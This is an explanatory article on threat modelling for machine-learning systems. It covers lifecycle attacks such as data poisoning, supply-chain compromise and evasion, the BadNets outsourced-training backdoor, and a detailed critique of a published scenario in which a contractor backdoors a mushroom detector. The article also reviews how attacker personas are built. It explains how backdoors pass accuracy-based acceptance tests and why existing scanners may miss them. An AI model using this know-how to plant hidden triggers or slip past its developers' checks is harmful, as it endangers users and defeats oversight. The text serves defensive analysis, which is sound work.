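# Attacker personas, motives and attack timelines in threat modelling for AI systems

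## Threat modelling and attacks on machine-learning systems

Threat modelling is a security engineering practice in which people who build or defend a system study a description of it, look for ways it could fail or an attacker could abuse it, and decide what to do about each one. The resulting threat model is a structured account of what could go wrong, who or what could cause it, and how the defenders intend to respond. It may be a diagram with a list or a few pages of notes. Some analysts add a story in which they invent an attacker with a motive, choose a way in, and date every step. A 2026 paper does this for a phone app that identifies mushrooms. Whether such stories are worth the effort depends on what threat modelling already does without them and on which attacks a machine-learning system is vulnerable to.

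### Four questions

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a short statement of principles by fifteen practitioners, reduces threat modelling to four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether the job was good enough. Adam Shostack, a consultant who helped develop the questions between 2006 and 2014, explains their wording in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024).

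A team usually answers the first question, "What are we working on?", with a drawing, often a data-flow diagram (boxes for the parts of the system, arrows for the data that moves between them). Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because "building" tempts a team to re-examine everything it has already built and reopen old decisions. He deliberately keeps the second question, "What can go wrong?", loose so that an executive or a junior developer can answer it without jargon. The usual answer to the third, "What are we going to do about it?", is a control, meaning a measure that prevents, detects or limits an attack, but a team may also accept the risk, pass it to someone else, or drop the feature. Shostack's example of a feature to drop is a sign-up form's collection of identity-document pictures that nobody uses again.

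Shostack's fourth question asks whether the team did a "good job", where the Manifesto asks whether it did a "good enough" job. He grants that the Manifesto's wording suits beginners, but thinks it draws attention away from slower signs of quality, such as whether outside testers find fewer or less severe problems over the years. This question is the hardest of the four to answer, since a team rarely learns which threats it missed.

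### Starting from parts, assets or attackers

Systems are too big to examine all at once, so analysts need a starting point, and Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Focused Approaches* describes three. At a company that sells street-sign recognition software to carmakers, a system-focused analyst would draw the servers, data stores and connections and go through them one at a time. An asset-focused analyst would list the things whose loss or alteration would most harm the company, such as the labelled photographs and the trained model, and work outwards from there. An attacker-focused analyst would begin with a rival firm or an angry employee and consider that attacker's motive, means and points of entry. Attacker personas, which describe invented but typical attackers, belong to this last approach.

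The standard checklist for the system-focused approach is STRIDE: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (doing something and then denying it), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The analyst checks each element of the diagram for all six. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends STRIDE to novices, who might otherwise forget a whole category, but warns that it may miss design flaws that only thinking like an attacker will catch.

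Few practitioners treat the three approaches as mutually exclusive. Microsoft's engineers concentrate on the system, while its penetration testers study both the system and the attacker. The Threat Modeling Manifesto lists too much focus on adversaries, assets or techniques as one of the habits that spoil a threat model.

### The argument for assets

Programmers write the rules of ordinary software, but in machine learning a training algorithm derives them from data. The result is a model, a large set of numbers called parameters or weights that turns an input into an output. *Threat Modeling for AI*, by the Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), points out that an attacker can therefore change what the model does without tampering with the model itself, by changing the data, the training procedure or the checks that the developers run.

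They argue that existing frameworks handle this poorly because the frameworks work from the top down. MITRE's ATLAS, for instance, describes the steps of known attacks on AI systems. A defender takes one attack and looks for a weakness in the product that would permit each step. This requires visibility into the whole pipeline, and the defender has to start again with each new attack. Modern AI products make this harder because the work is spread over many separate infrastructures, a weakness that looks harmless in one place may combine with another elsewhere, and most developers use third-party datasets or pre-trained models without having seen how they were made.

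Their alternative runs from the bottom up. The defender goes through the system's weaknesses once and records, for each, which asset it exposes and what an attacker could do to that asset. The paper distinguishes eight types of asset:

- inputs
- outputs
- the details that accompany outputs, such as confidence scores
- datasets
- model parameters
- the criteria for validating or monitoring the model
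- the results of that validation or monitoring
- hyperparameters, which are the settings of the model and its training

It also distinguishes nine attacker capabilities: four degrees of reading an asset, four of writing to it, and the power to withhold it. A separate library lists the minimum capabilities each known attack requires. An attack is in scope if the recorded capabilities cover its requirements. The library can be reused for other products, and each new attack needs only one new entry.

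A backdoor illustrates the comparison. It is hidden behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. In the paper's example, an attacker wants to get offensive advertisements past an image filter. It is enough for the attacker to be able to add some examples to the training data, without being able to read the rest, and to make small changes to the advertisements submitted later. An attacker who can add training examples but cannot submit altered advertisements, perhaps because nobody will sell them advertising space, can create a backdoor but cannot use it.

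The method does improve reuse, but it has a gap that matters for attacker stories because its comparison leaves out motive. An attack is in scope if the capabilities suffice, whether or not anyone would want to carry it out. When defenders cannot see how a supplier made a component, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues allow them to assume less danger based on records of its origin, its wide use, or the supplier's reputation. A list of assets does not help defenders assess reputation, which requires a judgement about people.

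### Who can reach the system, and when

The life of a machine-learning system can be divided into more or fewer stages, depending on preference. *Landseer* (2026) uses four stages, *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) lists nineteen, and *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) has thirty-two. Six stages are enough to separate the main classes of attack.

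During data collection, data engineers and labellers handle the data directly, and anyone who runs a website or hosts a public dataset that the developers use handles it indirectly. The attack at this stage is data poisoning, which means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, describe a crude form, in which the attacker swaps labels to degrade the model, and a subtler one that plants a trigger. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that in current systems an attacker may also poison a chatbot's reference documents, its memory or the tests used to grade it, so an analyst should always specify what is being poisoned.

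At the training stage, data scientists have access, as do the cloud company that rents out the computers and any contractor who does the job. They can do everything a data poisoner can, and can also tamper with the learning procedure. Pauling, Gimson and colleagues call this logic corruption and consider it very hard to defend against (*A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures*, 2022). Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend a simple control, which is to give the training process read-only access to the dataset. But they also describe an attacker who uses a compromised software library to alter copies of the images just before the model trains on them. Developers rarely keep these copies, so nobody reviews them.

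During evaluation, testers, sometimes from an outside firm, measure how well the model performs. A thief who reads their results learns where the model is weak, and an insider who edits the results or the pass mark can get a bad model approved. No class of attack is specific to evaluation, but access to it makes the other classes easier to carry out.

At the packaging stage, someone saves the model as a file and puts it where others can download it. The danger here is supply-chain compromise, in which the attacker reaches the victim through a component the victim gets from elsewhere. The attacker may replace the model with a poisoned one or hide ordinary malware in the file. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) distinguishes the two because such malware attacks the computer that loads the model and does not change the model's predictions. Smith and Ingram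 report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and that others were still turning up a year later.

At deployment, operations engineers and hosting companies install the model, often after shrinking it to fit a phone or a car. Smith and Ingram cite experiments in which the shrinking triggered behaviour that an attacker had planted earlier. Anyone who can copy the installed file can steal the model.

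In the last stage, when the system is in use, the public has access to it, if only by sending inputs and reading the answers. That is enough for evasion, where the attacker alters an input slightly so that a model nobody has tampered with gets it wrong. It is also enough for a slower kind of model theft, where the attacker sends many queries and builds a copy of the model from the answers. A backdoor planted months earlier also takes effect at this stage, when somebody presents the trigger.

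Many developers feed users' reactions back into the next round of training, so a hostile user can also poison the training data.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its lifecycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. "Goals" refers to the property of the system that the attacker wants to violate, such as its integrity or privacy. None of the five headings covers the attacker's motives for doing so.

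### Outsourced training and the test a backdoor can pass

One relationship gives an attacker nearly everything at once, namely that of a contractor who trains the model. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, set it out in a form that later work still uses. A customer wants a neural network (the layered type of model behind most image recognition) but lacks the computing power to train one. The customer sends the trainer a description of the network: how many layers, how large, of what kind. The trainer sends back the parameters, $\Theta'$. The customer does not fully trust the trainer and so runs an acceptance test, measuring accuracy on a set of examples that the trainer has never seen. The rule is to accept the model if

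$$\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta'}, D_{valid}) \ge a^*,$$

that is, if the accuracy $\mathcal{A}$ of the network $F$ with those parameters, on the held-out data $D_{valid}$, reaches an agreed level $a^*$. The level might come from a contract, from experience, or from a simpler model that the customer trained in-house.

A malicious trainer then wants the model to reach a held-out accuracy of $a^*$ and to give different answers from an honest model whenever the trigger is present. These aims hardly conflict, because the model's behaviour on triggered inputs doesn't affect held-out accuracy if no example in the held-out set carries the trigger. Even if one photograph in a thousand happened to carry it, a wrong answer on that photograph would lower accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point, which any customer would put down to chance.

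Gu and colleagues first tested the backdoor attack on handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. They trained a network for each of the ninety possible swaps of one digit for another. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without poisoned images, and the swap failed on at most 0.09 per cent of triggered images. Poisoning a larger share of the training images made the trigger more reliable but raised the error on clean images, so an attacker has reason to limit that share.

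The street-sign experiment is closer to real life. A detector without a backdoor averaged 90.0 per cent accuracy on clean images. Three backdoored detectors, with a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower as triggers, averaged 89.3, 87.1 and 90.2 per cent, and each misclassified more than 90 per cent of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. With the bomb trigger, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 per cent. A customer who had set an accuracy target for each class of sign might well have noticed, even without a clean version of the model for comparison. The other two triggers reduced accuracy much less, so per-class targets are a useful but unreliable control.

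Retraining does not reliably remove a backdoor either. In one experiment, a backdoored network for American traffic signs was retrained on Swedish ones. It scored 74.9 per cent on clean images, slightly better than the 72.7 per cent of a network retrained from one without a backdoor. On images containing the trigger, it scored 61.6 per cent, while the other network scored 70.2 per cent.

These networks are small by present standards, but the test would have the same weakness with larger ones, because the customer does not know which inputs to try. Smith and Ingram recommend digital signatures for downloaded models. A signature protects against a stranger who swaps the file during download, but not against the supplier who signed it.

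### Precision, recall and mean average precision

Accuracy suits a model that gives one answer per picture, but a detector has to find and name several objects in a picture, so it needs other measures. Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are right, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. If the test photographs contain 50 stop signs and the detector reports 40, of which 36 are real, its precision is 36/40, or 90 per cent, and its recall is 36/50, or 72 per cent. Reporting only very high-confidence detections tends to raise precision and lower recall.

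Mean average precision (mAP) puts that trade-off into one number: it is the average precision of each class of object, averaged again over all the classes. For one class, the tester ranks the reports from most to least confident, notes the precision each time a real object turns up, and averages those values over all the real objects, with a zero for any that the detector missed. Suppose there are two stop signs and three reports, which in order of confidence are right, wrong and right. The precision is 1/1 at the first sign and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is 0.83. If speed-limit signs score 0.63, the mAP over the two classes is 0.73. (Versions differ in detail, for instance in how closely the detector must outline an object for the report to count.)

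A contract can set its target in any of these measures, but all of them are calculated from the same held-out photographs. If those photographs lack the trigger, asking for mAP instead of accuracy gives the customer no more protection. With many classes, mAP may also hide a side effect like the bomb trigger's. If a detector for a hundred classes lost twelve points on one class, its mAP would fall by about a tenth of a point.

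## A worked case: the mushroom app and its outsourced developer

In January 2026, Dridi, Bennaceur and Ben Hassouna published a backdoor attack on an object detector and a story about who might carry it out. The story uses the outsourced training scenario that Gu and colleagues described in 2017. A company wants a phone app that identifies mushrooms and hires an outside team to train the model. The team's lead developer is hostile and delivers a detector that does well on ordinary photographs but labels a deadly mushroom edible whenever the photograph contains a trigger. Eight months after delivery, a user eats a mushroom that the app mislabelled this way and dies.

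The people and dates are fictional, but the detector is real. Dridi and colleagues trained it with and without the backdoor and published scores for both versions, so readers can check parts of the story against measurements.

### Personas, motive, vector and roadmap

Dridi and colleagues build the scenario in four steps. They invent the personas, consider the attacker's motives, choose an attack vector, and date the events in a "fictive roadmap".

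The case has three personas. The manager of MushroomAI starts the project, agrees the requirements with the contractor and decides whether to accept the model. BadMushroom, the lead developer of the outsourced team, is the attacker. The end user, who relies on the app, becomes the victim. BadMushroom's motive may be "financial, political, or purely evil", and Dridi and colleagues do not say which.

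The attack vector is the outsourcing contract. It gives BadMushroom control over the photographs, their labels and the training, so BadMushroom doesn't have to break into anything.

The goal is far more specific than the motive. BadMushroom wants the app to identify *Amanita phalloides*, the death cap, as *Russula delica*, which the dataset lists as edible. The death cap is the obvious choice for a story about a lethal error. *Mushroom Poisoning*, by O'Malley and O'Malley, attributes 95 per cent of deaths from mushroom poisoning to it.

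The roadmap has seven stages. The last column of this table is inferred from who holds what at each date and is not part of the scenario.

| Date | Actor | Action | What the customer could have seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 to Jan 2024 | Manager | Starts the project, hires BadMushroom's team and agrees an accuracy margin with it | That the contract rests on a single pass mark |
| Feb to Mar 2024 | Outsourced team | Collects and labels photographs, then trains a clean baseline model | The dataset and the baseline, on request |
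| Mar to Apr 2024 | BadMushroom | Offers to look for ways to improve the model, and prepares the trigger | The offer, which looks like diligence |
| Apr to May 2024 | BadMushroom | Adds poisoned examples to the training data and trains again | Changed labels, by comparing the data with an earlier copy |
| June 2024 | BadMushroom, then the manager | BadMushroom delivers the model; the manager tests it on clean photographs and accepts it | The overall score, and a score for each class if the manager asks |
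| Aug 2024 | MushroomAI's own developers and the manager | The developers finish the app; the manager approves it and the company releases it | An app that behaves normally |
| Feb 2025 | An unidentified adversary and the user | The adversary places a trigger on a death cap; the user trusts the app, eats the mushroom and dies | A death that looks like an ordinary mistake by the app |

The order of the stages is more informative than the dates, because BadMushroom's team trains the baseline in March and does not poison the training data until April. A clean model and a clean dataset therefore both exist for a few weeks, and a customer who asked for copies then could have compared them with the June delivery. In the story nobody asks, and BadMushroom uses the baseline to check that the backdoor has not visibly damaged the model's scores.

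The intervals between events matter a little more than the dates, which could all move by a year without changing anything. The first death comes eight months after acceptance, so an investigation would depend on training records that the company had no particular reason to keep for that long.

### What Dridi and colleagues measured

The detector is YOLOv7, a widely used model that processes each picture in a single pass. Dridi and colleagues trained it on photographs of five kinds of mushroom, of which the dataset labels three edible and two poisonous. They then trained a second version on data that included death caps with a trigger and a false label. The scores below are percentages on clean photographs, with the original model's score first and the backdoored model's second.

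| | mAP | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five classes | 95.1 → 95.6 | 86.4 → 81.7 | 91.6 → 95.0 |
| *Russula delica* (edible) | 97.5 → 98.6 | 77.7 → 64.2 | 100 → 100 |
| Death cap (deadly) | 91.6 → 87.6 | 83.8 → 73.9 | 81.5 → 94.7 |

(For a single class, the mAP column gives that class's average precision. One of the published tables prints 95.51 per cent as the honest model's overall mAP, but its own class figures average 95.14, so 95.1 is almost certainly right.)

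When the trigger was present, the backdoored model misidentified every death cap as *Russula delica*, as the attacker intended, with 100 per cent precision and recall.

### Why the manager accepts the model

The scenario does not give the agreed accuracy margin. If it was an mAP of 95 per cent, the honest model would have passed by 0.1 percentage points and the backdoored one by 0.6. The higher score also supports BadMushroom's cover story, since the developer had offered in March to look for improvements and could point to one in June.

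The scores for single classes look worse. Both models find every *Russula delica* in the test photographs, so the number of false reports can be worked out from precision alone. For every 100 real specimens, the clean model makes about 29 false reports and the backdoored model about 56. False reports of death caps also roughly double, from 16 to 33 per 100 real death caps. Dridi and colleagues describe the loss of precision as almost 10 per cent for both classes, which is right for the death cap, but precision for *Russula delica* fell by 13.5 points. BadMushroom tampered with the labels of these two classes, so they are the natural place to look for side effects.

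A minimum precision of 70 per cent for each class would have stopped the backdoored model and let the honest one through, but a minimum of 60 per cent would have let both through. The manager has no way to choose between those thresholds without knowing what an honest model scores. The honest model is also least precise on *Russula delica*, so a contractor could explain a poor result by saying, with some truth, that the species is hard to recognise.

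The manager therefore needs a baseline model, but the only one in the roadmap belongs to the attacker's team. Asking BadMushroom for it in June would be of limited use, because a dishonest contractor could hand over a worse model and call it the baseline. Hiring a second contractor to train one on the final dataset would not help, because the new model would pick up the same backdoor. The baseline has to be trained on photographs that BadMushroom's team could not have altered, or on a copy of the dataset made before April.

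The same difficulty affects the acceptance test. The manager runs it on a "clean validation set", but in the roadmap only the outsourced team collects photographs. If the manager's test photographs also come from that team, BadMushroom has chosen the images used in the test.

### How much the class scores would really reveal

The drop in precision is weaker evidence than it looks. Precision and recall both depend on the confidence at which the tester starts counting a detector's reports. In the copy of the YOLOv7 scoring code on Hugging Face, the program chooses this cut-off itself. It takes the level at which the F1 score, averaged over the classes, is highest. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number:

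$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Two models can end up with different cut-offs. Ultralytics, a company that develops later versions of YOLO, tells users of its software not to quote these columns as "the model's precision", because they are usually calculated at a different cut-off from the one the finished product will use.

If Dridi and colleagues used the standard code, part of the change may come from a lower confidence cut-off for the backdoored model. Their figures are consistent with this. For death caps, precision fell by 10 points and recall rose by 13, while F1 rose only from about 82.6 to 83.0 per cent. For *Russula delica*, average precision rose even though precision fell. This can happen when most of the additional false reports have low confidence, and a higher cut-off would then remove many of them.

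The death cap's fall in average precision from 91.6 to 87.6 per cent is the more reliable warning, because average precision does not depend on a single cut-off. But the fall is small, and the published comparison covers only one clean model and one backdoored model, so it does not show how much the figure would vary if the clean model were trained twice. A manager with an independent baseline would have had grounds to ask questions in June, but hardly proof. It would be more useful to compare the two models class by class, at the cut-off the app was going to use.

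### Ordinary errors

The honest model would also have been dangerous. At the cut-off used for the table, about 22 per cent of its *Russula delica* detections are wrong. Some of these errors may be harmless, such as another edible species, a badly outlined mushroom or a patch of leaves, but the published figures do not separate them. The honest model also misses 18.5 per cent of death caps, either labelling them as another species or not detecting them at all. The backdoored model misses only 5.3 per cent on clean photographs. Without a trigger, the backdoored model might therefore have protected users better from death caps, though the cut-off may explain some of the difference.

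Real apps face a much harder task than telling five kinds of mushroom apart, and they do badly at it. *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs* (2023) tested three popular apps on photographs of 78 expert-identified specimens from Victoria, Australia. The best app identified 49 per cent correctly and the other two 35 per cent each. They recognised the death cap in 67, 60 and 27 per cent of cases, and the app that did best on death caps was one of the two that scored 35 per cent overall. *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*, in the South Gippsland Sentinel-Times, describes a later study that tested 12 tools on more than 100 photographs and found that the best was wrong almost one time in seven.

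General-purpose AI models have not removed the problem. In September 2026, the company Quesma tested current models on 1,040 photographs of 55 European species, and the best score for naming the species was 65 per cent. When Quesma asked in ordinary language what a mushroom was, several models identified poisonous specimens as edible species. In the examples Quesma chose to publish, most of these answers included a warning not to eat the mushroom. According to the Sentinel-Times, identification apps tend to show a single name without saying how uncertain it is.

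People have been harmed this way with no attacker involved. A Prague hospital treated a patient who had eaten a death cap because an app recommended it as edible, according to *Aplikace označila jedovatou muchomůrku za jedlou. Lékaři varují před houbařením s AI*, a report by the Czech television channel ČT24. In China, a nine-year-old boy developed acute liver failure after eating mushrooms that an app had identified as non-toxic, and recovered after eight days in hospital, according to Global Times' *Boy almost dies after family eats poisonous mushrooms*. *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning*, a medical review by Dimitrova, Cherneva and colleagues (2026), concludes that such tools vary in reliability and cannot replace identification by an expert.

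The backdoor still matters because it lets the attacker choose when the app fails, which ordinary error does not. But a threat model for MushroomAI that contained only BadMushroom would miss ordinary error, the likelier way for the app to kill someone. Ordinary errors also help hide the attack, because a company that hears of a death in February 2025 has little reason to suspect sabotage when apps already confuse edible and poisonous mushrooms. The scenario has no stage at which anyone investigates.

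A better acceptance test would at least distinguish dangerous mistakes from inconvenient ones. FungiCLEF 2024, a recognition contest described by ImageCLEF, scored entries partly by the average cost of their mistakes:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W(y_i, q(x_i)),$$

where $y_i$ is the true species in observation $i$, $q(x_i)$ is the model's answer, and $W$ is the cost of the answer. Calling a poisonous mushroom edible costs 100, calling an edible one poisonous costs 1, and confusing two edible or two poisonous species costs nothing. Suppose one model gets 990 of 1,000 observations right but calls ten poisonous mushrooms edible, while another gets only 900 right but errs solely by calling edible mushrooms poisonous. The first has an accuracy of 99 per cent and a loss of 1.0. The second has an accuracy of 90 per cent and a loss of 0.1. A manager with a single accuracy threshold would buy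 the wrong one.

The contest also included species that were not in the training data, and entrants had to label these "unknown". This is a sensible test for an app with five classes, because the contest's training data covered 1,604 species, most of them from Denmark alone.

Scoring errors by the harm they cause would make the manager look closely at confusion between deadly and edible species, which is the kind of mistake BadMushroom aims to produce. Like mAP, though, it would not reveal the backdoor.

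### The missing accomplice

In the last stage of the roadmap, somebody has to place a trigger on a death cap. The scenario barely describes this person, and Dridi and colleagues attribute the act to "any adversary with a specific motivation". This is an odd omission in a method built on personas, since this adversary performs the only act in the scenario that directly endangers anyone.

The role is also demanding. The adversary must know that the backdoor exists and what activates it, so they must either be BadMushroom or have learned this from BadMushroom. They must also find a death cap and expect a user of the app to come across it, photograph it and eat it. An adversary who wants to kill a specific person and knows that person's habits this well has little need for a fifteen-month software project. The plan makes more sense if any victim will do, but it then depends on a stranger finding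 the right mushroom.

The scenario as written has one ending, which could fit any of several motives. Choosing one would have helped. A rival company that wanted to ruin MushroomAI would want several poisonings soon after the launch, with plenty of publicity and the blame clearly on the app. A murderer would want a single death that nobody investigated. A blackmailer might never place a trigger on anything, because a demonstration on a photograph would be threatening enough. These attackers could all use the same backdoored model, and their roadmaps might be identical up to June 2024. After that, the roadmaps would differ, and so would the signs a defender should look for, such as a cluster of incidents for the rival or an anonymous message for the blackmailer.

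There is no evident reason for the date of the death either. The roadmap doesn't specify a country, but in the Czech Republic, for example, the main mushroom season is September and October, according to ČT24. An app released there in August would be past its busiest weeks by February. A six-month gap between release and attack may be plausible, for example if the adversary was waiting for a particular person, but there is no reason for it in the story.

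Dridi and colleagues also did not test the last stage, which has no persona. The perfect score on triggered images comes from photographs to which they had added the trigger digitally. They argue that a physical version would be easy to produce, but they did not put one on a mushroom and photograph it in the woods, where light, angle and dirt all vary.

### Untested defences

Dridi and colleagues say they did not test their attack against existing defences, and that future work should try STRIP, Neural Cleanse and ABS. Neural Cleanse and ABS start from a finished model and look for a pattern that would switch its answers to a particular class. This might seem to be what the manager needed in June, since it doesn't require knowing the trigger.

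*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that these tools assume one label per picture, an assumption that fails for detectors. A newer tool, ODSCAN, adapts the same idea to detectors. It fails when an attack does not target a particular pair of classes, but BadMushroom's attack targets the death cap and *Russula delica*, so ODSCAN would be a natural first test. Another tool, MIA, works only on detectors that first propose regions of the picture and then classify them, which rules out YOLOv7.

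So the manager could not have run the best-known scanners on the delivered file and trusted the result. It is an open question whether a scanner made for detectors would have found this backdoor, and the answer affects how far readers can rely on the June stage. The experiment shows that the model passes an accuracy test, but not that it would pass an inspection by a customer looking for a backdoor.

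### How new the method is

Security teams were using fictional attackers and attack sequences long before 2026, so the personas and timelines that Dridi and colleagues present as "new concepts" are new at most to papers on backdoors.

*Mask-based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) has a more conventional threat model, set out in two short paragraphs. It describes the familiar attack by a malicious trainer and also covers a victim who adopts a ready-made model without checking it properly. The only people in it are "the attacker" and "the victim", and it gives no reason for the attack and no dates.

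This is the same attack as BadMushroom's, and a two-paragraph threat model is enough for a reader who only wants to know what access the attacker needs. But such a threat model stops at delivery. Dridi and colleagues continue to February 2025, which brings in the company's own app developers, the release and the user. They also start in November 2023, which shows that an honest baseline once existed and who had it. They draw the general conclusion that outsourcing requires a trustworthy third party. The roadmap supports the more practical conclusion that the manager should have obtained the data and the baseline in March.

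The story also covers only one of the three backdoor effects considered in the 2024 paper. A backdoor may make the detector overlook an object, give it the wrong name, or report one that isn't there, but BadMushroom's model only gives a wrong name. An app that failed to report a death cap in a basket of edible mushrooms could be just as deadly, and a team that had the story in mind might not think to test for that failure.

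### What one case can establish

An invented case can show that a series of steps fits together and where a check is missing. Here each step requires only the access gained in the previous one, at least until the model reaches the public. The experiment supports the step a sceptical manager would be most likely to doubt, that a model can improve its overall score while carrying a backdoor.

The mushroom app case does not show how often contractors sabotage models. The 100 per cent success rate applies only given a hostile developer, a manager who has accepted the model, and a photograph containing the trigger. The probability of all three occurring has to be estimated separately, and describing the scenario in detail does not increase it.

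One story also cannot reveal which threats its authors overlooked. In November 2023, when the fictional manager starts the project, the security firm Trail of Bits published a review of YOLOv7, the detector that Dridi and colleagues would later use. *Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model* (2023) warns that pickle files, a common format for storing models, can be made to run an attacker's program on the computer that opens them. The full report judges the YOLOv7 code unsuitable for security-critical applications, partly because it does so little to check the files it loads. An attacker who could manipulate a model, data or configuration file could easily crash the system. In June 2024, the manager of MushroomAI opens a file from BadMushroom to measure the model's accuracy. An attack of this kind would succeed when the file was opened, whatever the accuracy test then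 showed.

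## How security teams build personas and attack sequences

Security writers were inventing attackers with names and habits long before BadMushroom. Robert Barnard's 1988 book *Intrusion Detection Systems* describes four: Derek, a 19-year-old addict who steals to pay for drugs; Charlie, a cat burglar with seven convictions; Bruno, a "gentleman criminal" who prefers art; and Abdurrahman, who leads a militant cell with technical help from a small government. *Attacker Lists*, an appendix to Shostack's threat modelling textbook (2014), collects these and several later sets. Shostack warns that teams who start from such short descriptions soon end up arguing about what the attacker can do. They might disagree, for example, about whether a terrorist with a state sponsor can also use its laboratories. A one-line description contains no evidence to settle the argument, and much of the later work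 on attacker personas is an attempt to supply it.

### From invented users to invented attackers

Personas come from software design. Alan Cooper, a usability specialist, developed them in his 1999 book *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*. According to *Here's Johnny* (Atzeni, Cameroni and colleagues, 2011), Cooper complained that programmers who design for "the user" stretch that user to fit whatever they have already built. He told them to design for one particular person instead. This person is fictional, but the designer has to base them on research. In a later version of the process, designers interview real users, work out how their behaviour differs and look for patterns before writing the description.

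Between 1999 and 2003, Dave Aucsmith, Brendan Dixon and Robin Martin-Emerson applied the idea at Microsoft to what they called "anti-users". They analysed FBI data on cyber-attacks and found that the attackers clustered best by motive and skill, with four motives (curiosity, personal fame, personal gain and national interest) and four levels of skill. The lowest level was the "script kiddie", who runs other people's tools without understanding them, and the highest was a specialist with something like doctoral training and plenty of money. Sixteen combinations were possible, but the team derived only eight personas from the data.

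One of the eight is David Bradley, a first-year computer science student who never attacks early in the morning because he is asleep. Another, JoLynn Dobney, is a technician at a manufacturing plant who keeps knocking her local library's website offline over a 25-cent late fee. The fee is a useful detail because library staff might otherwise assume nobody would bother to attack their site.

Steele and Jia proposed "anti-personas" in 2008, along with anti-scenarios and anti-use cases. Atzeni and colleagues found the proposal intriguing but speculative, because they knew of nobody who had built attacker models using Cooper's principles. They do not mention Microsoft's personas. Their paper sets out a procedure that other teams could follow.

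### Irwin, the thief of intellectual property

Atzeni and colleagues worried about stereotypes of attackers. Teams often find threats by brainstorming with security experts, on the theory that attackers brainstorm too, but the experts may not see the system as an attacker would. A team that imagines a "super-hacker" may spend too much on defence. Generic ratings can also mislead. CAPEC, a public catalogue of attack patterns, rates the likelihood of one attack on login protocols as high, but the attack may be unlikely from an unskilled attacker who can't carry it out or a skilled one who has no interest in the product.

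The procedure was first tried in webinos, an EU-funded project to let web applications run across phones, computers, televisions and cars. The team wrote six attacker personas, including an unskilled script kiddie, a semi-professional spammer, and a former employee whose access nobody had revoked. The paper's main example is Irwin, a professional software developer who steals intellectual property.

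Attackers rarely give interviews, so the team began by searching the web for judgments, pleas and sentences in cybercrime cases. It then grouped similar cases and picked significant examples. It also added material from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes web security guidance, and anecdotes from the project's security experts.

Next, the analysts went through the sources sentence by sentence and wrote down what each one implied about the attacker. This gave 20 to 50 short facts per persona (23 for Irwin). One source quoted a professor who remembered a former student as bright, ambitious, driven and "an excellent competitive ballroom dancer". The analysts kept the first three and left out the dancing. But they kept a remark by friends that he had a quiet sense of humour, which seems no more relevant to theft than the dancing. So the analysts' judgement affects the persona from an early stage.

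The third step was meant to limit that influence. The analysts wrote each fact on a sticky note and moved the notes around a whiteboard until stable groups formed. The procedure calls for two or three people, who question one another about what each note means and put notes that don't fit elsewhere into a group labelled "Unknown". The notes about Irwin formed ten groups, some of which overlapped. One concerned how far he respects agreements and contracts, another how much he could learn about his employer's security, and another how far he could exploit his colleagues' careless habits.

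The analysts then turned each cluster into a claim. The cluster about agreements became "Irwin does not respect contracts". They recorded the support for each claim in a form that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin devised for analysing arguments:

- The *grounds* are the facts from the cluster.
- The *warrant* is the rule that leads from those facts to the claim, and its *backing* is the reason to believe the rule.
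- A *rebuttal* is anything that counts against the claim.
- The *qualifier* says how certain the claim is.

Suppose a court found that a developer had copied his employer's code in breach of a confidentiality agreement. That finding would be the grounds. The warrant might be that people who break one such agreement tend to break others, and a rebuttal might be that he believed the code was his. The qualifier would be something like "presumably". Each of Irwin's claims has the qualifier "presumably" or "always", depending on how well the cluster supported the claim and how reliable the source was.

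The writer started the story only after this, and could add colour but had to stay within the claims. A reader who doubts a sentence about Irwin can therefore trace it to a claim, then to the facts behind that claim, and then to a source, which isn't possible for BadMushroom.

The evidence for Irwin is still thin. Twenty-three facts across ten clusters average little more than two per claim, unless some facts count more than once. "Always" is a strong word for a claim with so little support.

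#### What the workshop did with the personas

The project then held a two-day workshop for mobile developers, security specialists and usability experts. On the first day they reviewed ordinary user personas, written by a similar method, and looked for habits that an attacker could exploit. On the second day they discussed the attackers in the same way. One of the security experts then led the group in drawing attack trees, which are diagrams of the ways an attacker could reach a goal. The trees covered unauthorised access to data and to sensitive functions, and misuse of the system's resources.

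The participants often used the personas to decide whether an attacker would take a particular step. One tree included tricking a user into installing a web application. When the participants asked how Irwin would do this, they discussed trust between colleagues, since Irwin works in an office and his victims know him. A stranger would have to find another way, so the same step may need different controls against different attackers.

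Atzeni and colleagues report that by the end of the workshop everyone was clear about each attacker's motives and capabilities, and that the personas made the attacks more believable to people outside security. Both observations come from the people who designed the method. No other group drew the same trees without personas, so the workshop shows that a team can use such personas but not whether they improved the trees.

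#### Attackers without court records

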